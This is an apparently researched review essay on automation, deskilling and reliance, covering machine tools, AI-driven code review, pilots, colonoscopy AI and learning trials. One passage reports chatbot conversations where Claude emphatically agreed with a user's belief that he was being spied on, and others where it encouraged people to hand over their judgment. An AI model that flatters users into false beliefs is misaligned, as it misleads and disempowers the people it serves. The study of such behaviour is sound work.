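A machine's designers may settle some of these questions before it reaches a workplace. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) examines the automation of machine tools, such as lathes, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists had traditionally guided these tools by hand, ear and eye.

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller companies developed a method called record-playback. A machinist made one part while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The rival method, numerical control, started from the engineering drawing. Programmers described the part mathematically and converted the description into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so no machinist had to make a first part. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US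 Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

Numerical control became the standard. Noble, in *Forces of Production*, argues that industry rejected other, equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production. His evidence on the role of the Air Force is strong. It spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. At first only one toolmaker was willing to invest its own money. Then, from 1955, the Air Force committed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories and for the contractors to learn to use them. Toolmakers competed to meet its specifications and had little reason to make anything cheaper. The Air Force also promoted a complicated programming language, and aircraft companies with simpler languages of their own adopted it for the sake of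 their contracts. The Air Force's unusual needs influenced what other customers could later buy, as the American navy's did with light-water reactors.

The same evidence makes it harder to establish that the motive was to control workers, since the Air Force's money could explain the outcome by itself. Parsons wanted to cut shapes that were difficult to make by hand, and record-playback still needed somebody to make the first one by hand. Record-playback also had technical shortcomings. It would not have protected most machinists either, because a few of them could have made recordings for everyone else to use, and a manager at General Electric liked it for that reason. An EBSCO reference article says both that numerical control solved a real technical problem and that managers expected programmable machines to weaken the machinists' power. Evidence of what companies chose when they had no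 Air Force contracts to win would help separate the two explanations.

Others doubted that numerical control took skill away from machinists. In 1984, The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, who ran a numerical control business and so had a commercial interest in the technology. He claimed that about 90% of the machines were in small workshops, and said he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which factories with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, so Kuttner's figure looks wrong.

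Kuttner's description of the work fits Noble's account better than Kuttner thought. Kuttner accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting. A sociologist whom Noble cites had found in the late 1960s that larger factories were moving planning from the shop floor to the office. In Kuttner's small workshops, the machinist both planned the cuts and ran the machine. Noble says that how a machine is used depends on the relative strength of managers and workers, and often differs from what its designers expected.

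### A target that AI helped to meet

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company emailed its engineers and set a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

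The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues caution that these figures do not measure how useful the added code was.

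Reviewers could not keep up because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approving most of the others they looked at without comment.

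Because the total had tripled, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with written comments also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work than before but covering a smaller share of the code.

The researchers detected no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written code. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain in five years.

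He and colleagues separated the effect of the tool from that of the mandate by comparing each developer's output before and after first using AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the gain grew with use. By their cautious estimate, it reached 46% at the level of use in April 2026, though some other methods gave much weaker results. Output changed by only about 10% at the date of the mandate, June 2025, when everyone's output should have jumped if the order alone had been enough.

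The mandate still mattered, because most developers started using Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, in the wave of adoption that followed. Every developer received the mandate at the same time, so these records can't show how many would have started without it. Competition may also have contributed to the officer's decision, since other companies were issuing similar demands, but the study has no evidence about the officer's motives.

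The company measured merged changes, and later began letting automated systems approve some of them. Neither the tool nor the target required it to review less. It could have let the queue grow, trained more reviewers or counted careful reviewing towards the target. This resembles the conventional coal face, where the cutters were paid by the yard and left some of the coal for the fillers to dig out.

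The company could reverse this decision, but doing so will take more human reviewing as output grows, unless the company is willing to merge code more slowly. At the volume of April 2026, getting back to 89% would take about 30% more human reviews than people were doing. Getting back to written comments on 39% of pull requests would take nearly twice as many reviews with comments. These estimates don't account for whether reviewers who mostly click "approve" remain good at finding faults.

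### Software that hands out the work

Unlike the developers, who could decide what to work on next, Uber's drivers take jobs that an algorithm offers them at a price it has calculated. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford University analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. After the change, drivers earned less and Uber kept a larger share of the fares. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs and found it harder to predict when work would come and what it would pay. Uber disputed the figures.

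The study covered several years and used trip records instead of drivers' memories. However, the drivers were volunteers whom the researchers recruited with trade union organisers. The study also had no comparison group that kept the old pricing, so other market changes, such as more drivers competing for trips, could explain some of the difference.

The drivers did the same work before and after, with the same cars and phones, but Uber had changed one of its rules. A driver can do no more about that rule than a miner could about the thickness of the coal, but Uber can change it at any time.

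### What a few workplaces can establish

One exception is enough to refute the claim that a machine requires a particular way of working, so the coal study is persuasive even though its main comparison covered only two coal faces. *Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010), a re-analysis of Barley's data, notes that several other studies have also found the same technology having very different consequences in similar organisations.

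Measuring how strongly a machine favours one arrangement over another requires many more workplaces. Trist and colleagues expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the worse composite ones, and said that comparing a single pair of faces could not reveal the average difference. They also described conventional working as the more widespread form, although composite working was possible with the same equipment. To learn why most pits did without composite working, a researcher would need to visit pits that had never considered it and any that had tried it and gone back.

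By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried a label saying AI had written them. The review policy and the way managers announced the target were the same for everyone there, so the researchers say that estimating the effects of either would require comparing several companies. Companies that use AI but differ in these respects may be hard to find.

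## Experiments on monitoring, skill and persistence

Experimenters can give a machine to half of a group and withhold it from the rest, whereas workplace researchers have to find comparisons that already exist. Many experiments of this kind bear on an argument in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about the people who supervise automated plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

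Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. Operators mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. She thought automation made both jobs harder, and her reasons can be tested separately.

People are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

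Skills also fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but one who is out of practice keeps overshooting and correcting. He also can't easily tell whether the plant or his own handling of it is at fault.

Operators have to take over when they are least ready. People who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching has to act without that preparation, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

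Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. The younger nurses at Ascension who had never used paper charts are an example of this. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Her paper reports no experiments, and later evidence supports some parts of her argument better than others.

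### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

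After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at noticing what it had missed. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the average detection rates as 33% with the steady routine and 82% with the changing one.

But when people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This counts against the idea that people can't watch a machine. In this experiment, they stopped checking it when other work needed their attention. Competing work is usual for a software engineer, for example, who reviews a colleague's code between writing her own. The experiment only partly tests Bainbridge's claim, because the sessions were short and the routine failed far more often than a good industrial system would. An operator who has seen no fault for six months may behave differently.

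People who examine every case can still go wrong if they see a machine's advice first. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. This suggests that expertise only partly protects people from a machine's mistakes. The experiment didn't test the radiologists without advice, so we can't tell how well they would have done alone.

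### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route the crew enters before departure. All said they had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with both switched off.

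The pilots could still fly fairly well without the autopilot or flight director. While descending towards the airport, they strayed by more than 10 knots from 15% of their assigned speeds without either aid, compared with 8% on autopilot. With so few pilots, that difference could easily be due to chance. After an abandoned landing, they missed more of their assigned speeds with the flight director on (38%) than with it off (6%).

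The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that a pilot in this position has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

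The researchers also switched off some of the aircraft's warnings without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with an altimeter, but five did not check it against the working altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots triggered the warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, and half triggered it at least four times. Air France flight 447 had also lost reliable airspeed readings before it crashed in 2009. These takeovers were probably easier than real ones, because a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

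The results fit Bainbridge's prediction about knowledge better than her prediction about physical skill. They also agree with a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots still scanned instruments and handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

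The 1971 experiment measured the same people before and after, which the NASA study did not. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots and tested nobody who had spent a career without automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faulty instruments. Fading skill is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because all the pilots remembered learning navigation well.

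Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep the skill by actively following what the computer does. That would be an easy remedy, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish that it works. Pilots who had sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments during airline training did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

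### Solving problems after the AI is gone

The pilots had decades of practice before anyone tested them, whereas most of the recent trials of AI last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these short trials, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone received 15 fraction problems, and a random group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar was then removed, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Payment did not depend on correct answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

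| Results without AI | Fractions, first trial | Fractions, second trial | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems solved by people who had used AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Problems solved by people who had not | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Problems skipped by people who had used AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Problems skipped by people who had not | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it excluded more of the weakest participants from the group without AI than from the group with it. It dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from GPT-5.

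In the second trial, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI appeared and used those scores to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the other group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away when they removed the AI, so that both groups lost something. The exclusion rates were now almost equal, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. For fractions, the best evidence is therefore of a modest loss in performance and an uncertain effect on persistence. The reading trial found clear differences in both, but it had far fewer participants and checked their ability beforehand with only one question.

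People do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the gap is unlikely to reflect lost skill. Part of it could come from the difference in practice, because people without AI had just worked through 11 problems while many of the others had been copying answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make unaided work feel slower and more tiring than it did before. Their trials did not separate these explanations.

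Later scores varied with how people said they had used the AI. In the second trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they had not used it solved 89%. But the people who did not use the AI had done almost the same thing as those without access to it, who solved 77%. Unless that difference is chance, the 37 people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions, or keener on them, than the early test could detect. The people who asked for hints may have been unusual too.

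*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. In the experiment, 124 people solved puzzles in which they worked out the order of six objects from five clues. For 20 minutes in the middle, some of them could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI reveal the correct place of one object. In a later round without AI, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. But at least 33 of the 75 people who had not asked for help could have done so, and they may have been quicker at the puzzles to begin with.

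Wu and colleagues did randomly assign the price of help, which allows a fairer comparison. Between the first and last rounds, people with no AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This is consistent with help slowing learning, but the gap between no AI and cheap help is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. In the last round, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people with no AI. All three groups improved, so the experiment concerns how fast people learned, not whether they lost skill.

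In a third experiment, closer to real work, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chatbot able to write all the code. The chatbot group scored 17% lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, according to *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time composing questions. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, notes that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

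They also watched recordings of every participant's screen and described six ways of using the chatbot. In three of them, people handed over most of the thinking, and average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked the chatbot for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The chatbot group had about 26 people, so each pattern covers only a few, and participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says participants knew a quiz was coming, which may have made them more careful than programmers with a deadline usually are.

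Researchers can get around the problem of choice by randomly assigning the tool's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a trial at a Turkish high school, published in 2025. During four mathematics practice sessions, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam, which everyone took without AI, its users scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as that group.

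So a better design avoided the loss, but the extra success in practice produced no detectable gain in the exam. The researchers had also given the second version the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether the hints or the correct solutions mattered.

AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. ChatGPT had written the help in advance, so learners could read the explanations but couldn't ask it to do the rest of their work.

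### What random assignment settles

If researchers assign enough people to groups at random, the groups will be much alike in ability, patience and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by too much to be chance, the difference must come from how the researchers treated them. The second fraction trial and the programming experiment are therefore good evidence that access to AI caused lower scores, at least for these people and tasks. This reasoning applies only to the groups as the researchers assigned them. It fails when more people drop out of one group than the other, or when researchers compare people who asked for hints with people who asked for answers.

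Random assignment also doesn't make up for an experiment being short. People in the fraction trials used AI for about ten minutes and took the test immediately, so the results can't show whether the gap would disappear by the next morning or grow with every day of use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. But university courses last weeks or months, so it is risky to extrapolate from them to a career of several decades.

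A lower score also does not establish dependence, since people who solve 71% of fraction problems instead of 77% can still do fractions. The programmers did not know Trio beforehand, so their lower scores show that they learned less, not that they lost a skill. The evidence on long exposure comes from studies like the one of airline pilots, in which researchers could not randomly assign people to fly without an autopilot for 20 years.

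A longer trial of the kind Park and colleagues recommend could randomly assign new employees to use different amounts of AI for a year. Researchers would test them without AI at the start and end of the year, then again after everyone had worked without AI for a month. The last test would measure how fast people relearn, which none of these AI trials measured. The trial would be expensive because the employer would have to accept slower work from some staff, and it would be hard to stop those staff from using AI.

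### Does it matter if the tool is always available?

Few people mind getting worse at long division. If a tool is always available, what matters is how well people perform with it, and a test without it measures a skill they will never need.

The numbers in the fraction trial make this a strong objection. Suppose people solve 77% of problems if they never use AI. With AI they solve 95% (a figure chosen for illustration), but when it is unavailable they solve only 71%. If it is unavailable for a share *p* of the time, they solve on average

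95(1 − *p*) + 71*p* = 95 − 24*p* percent.

This is better than 77% unless *p* exceeds 0.75, so they would do worse overall only if the AI were unavailable more than three-quarters of the time.

An average is a poor guide when failures are concentrated. Ireland's hospitals lost all their systems at once, with patients waiting, and the time saved by years of faster record-keeping couldn't help them that week. A pilot who needs to fly without the computer only once in 20 years may have several hundred passengers on board at the time. Liu and colleagues argue separately that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do every fraction for her.

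Having the tool available also doesn't help much if it is sometimes wrong. People don't check a calculator because it is almost never wrong, but programmers do have to check AI-written code, and Shen and Tamkin found that the chatbot group had learned less of the knowledge this requires. A second AI could check the first, but somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the second, which is the problem Bainbridge raised about alarms that stop working. Lost skill therefore matters more when people need that skill to judge the result. Anyone can see that a photograph is blurred, but spotting a flaw in a bridge design may take someone who could have designed the bridge.

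Unaided skill also affects bargaining power, and would do so even if the tool never broke down. A company whose staff can still do the work can refuse a price increase or a change in how the software operates, and carry on more slowly. If nobody there can do the work any more, the company has little effective control. Operators at one automated plant Bainbridge knew of could still run it themselves, and managers had to be present during the night shift to stop them switching the process to manual.

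## Observations of professionals and users who rely on automation

Most evidence about long-term use of automation comes from people who already relied on it at work or in their private lives. Researchers have studied doctors looking for early signs of bowel cancer, people asking a chatbot for personal advice, and drivers following satellite navigation.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the screen.

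Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI was switched on some days and off on others. The main analysis covers only examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. It excludes each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

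Before AI became routine, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to compare.

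Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. But Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

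Other things changed besides AI, and they may explain some or all of the drop in adenoma detection. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the drop remained. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. If those people had fewer adenomas, the doctors would have found fewer even if they looked just as carefully as before.

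The examinations with AI make this explanation more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than before they had AI at all. An earlier randomised trial found that the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors with undiminished skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of those patients without it (25.3/1.2), close to the 22.4% actually found in examinations done without AI.

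Budzyń and colleagues suggest the reverse, that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at examinations done without it. A Stanford gastroenterologist replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The Polish numbers are too small to show which reading is right, since even the difference between 25.3% and 22.4% could be due to chance.

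Workload may have mattered too. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI. Busy doctors may hurry, and there is no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important omission. She also finds it unclear how patients entered the study. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations before AI, and the article does not explain why separate clinics had such surprisingly similar totals. If the centres stopped counting at about 200, the actual rise in workload was smaller than it appears.

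The drop was also uneven. The centre with the highest initial rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the two lowest fell by about one point and four points. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But a centre can have an unusually good three months partly by luck, and its rate will then probably fall anyway, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing adenoma cases, because their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell by only 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

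Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They knew whether the system was on, and they may have searched the screen less actively because they were used to seeing growths marked on it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the picture less when they used AI.

### Testing doctors after the AI was gone

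Norwegian researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they do not require a laboratory report.

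| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the data do not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

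Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The effect may disappear once the AI has gone. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the system, and so were unlikely to become dependent on it. It did not improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it.

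A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. A letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), accepts that deskilling may be less of a problem there, but points out that doctors found large adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, the harm would occur while doctors are using AI, and testing them without it would not reveal it.

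Training with AI may also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors.

### Personal decisions in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that users relied on it too much. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. Overreliance is much harder to confirm than an adenoma, which a laboratory can identify. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message ending a relationship, for example, may or may not be relying on it too much.

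They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into judging the project as if she cared less about nature than she does, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Any of these could happen without her losing a skill, and losing a skill would disempower her in this sense only if she needed it to understand her situation or act on her values.

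Researchers can seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the possibility that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They used consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

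Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which made it the most common of the three kinds. In a typical case, Claude emphatically agreed with someone who believed that others were spying on him. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

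These percentages are less certain than they look. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that counts it as agreement when one says "severe" and the other says "moderate". Errors also matter more when real cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues say the method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

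Some people also described being unable to manage without Claude. They asked it questions such as "should I shower or eat first" and worried about reaching their message limit. This sounds like dependence, but nobody tested what they could do without it. Some may have had the same difficulties before they used a chatbot, and the study didn't compare using Claude with what they would otherwise have done, such as asking a friend.

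Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, people appeared to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me" was one phrase in the summaries). In 0.048%, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most expressed no regret.

The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never go back and tell the chatbot. The transcripts also don't show what a person did after the conversation ended, such as whether they sent the message word for word, rewrote it, or telephoned instead. And because the classifier processed each conversation separately, it could not detect whether a person became more reliant from month to month.

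### Changes over time and user ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months, so the releases cannot fully explain it.

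The mix of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, 30 of the remaining 600 are worrying. The rate has risen from 3% to 5% although nobody has become more reliant. Sharma and colleagues found increases within the riskiest subjects as well as overall, so a shift towards those subjects cannot be the whole explanation. But a drop in complaints within each subject could have raised the rates there in the same way.

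People gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation, and also to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where people had apparently acted against their values or accepted a judgment that was not their own, partly because the researchers identified these cases by looking for regret. A thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that a conversation helped someone, because people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain.

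Companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that predicts which answer a person would prefer, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that encouraged people to hand over their judgment. Training with this model would therefore not make the problem much worse, but it would not solve it either.

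Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models to rate the conversations. It had access to conversations that outsiders cannot see. Its results are hardly flattering, so deliberate bias in its favour is less of a worry. The researchers published their classification instructions, so another company could repeat the study on its own chatbot, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the ratings against the original conversations.

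### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Sharma and colleagues use navigation as an example of a harmless loss of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, but has GPS, is no less able to live by her values. The evidence about GPS concerns a more ordinary ability, remembering where places are.

In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot of McGill University published a study of 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lives did worse on tests of finding their way around virtual environments without it. Their heavier use did not seem to come from thinking they had a poor sense of direction. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years after the first tests, those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

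The retest is useful because it measured the same people's unaided ability twice, which neither the NASA study of pilots nor the analysis of Claude conversations did. But it included only 13 people, and in a group that small, a correlation of 0.6, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from under 0.1 to almost 0.9. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a driver whose memory for places is getting worse has a good reason to use GPS more, even if her sense of direction was fine when the study began.

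Research on London taxi drivers makes it more plausible that practice affects the ability to navigate. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire reported on 79 trainees who were learning the city's streets by heart. Part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, grew in those who qualified but not in those who failed or in people who did not train. This is evidence that years of intensive learning can change the brain, but it does not show that ordinary drivers lose much by following directions.

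### Lost ability, lower effort or a sensible choice

People who have lost an ability do worse even when they try hard, and need time to recover, whereas people who are just making less effort can improve as soon as they have a reason to concentrate. Relying on a tool is sensible if it leaves people better off overall, counting the days when it fails.

If AI did cause the drop in Poland, lower effort is a better explanation than lost ability. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after the AI was removed. Looking less carefully doesn't seem like a sensible choice either, because the doctors had no AI to rely on that day and their patients stood to suffer for it.

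The navigation study comes closest to showing lost ability, because it tested people without GPS after years of use. Relying on GPS may still be sensible, since it seldom fails and a driver who gets lost can usually stop and ask for directions. Losing the memory used for navigation would matter more if it also helps with other tasks, which the study did not establish.

The Claude conversations don't show whether users had lost an ability or were just making less effort, because nobody tested the users alone. A person who asks for a script may be unable to write one, or may just want to save half an hour. Regret is the best evidence that handing over a decision was a mistake by the person's own standards, but it appeared in very few conversations. Most uses of a chatbot may well be sensible, though transcripts alone can't confirm this.

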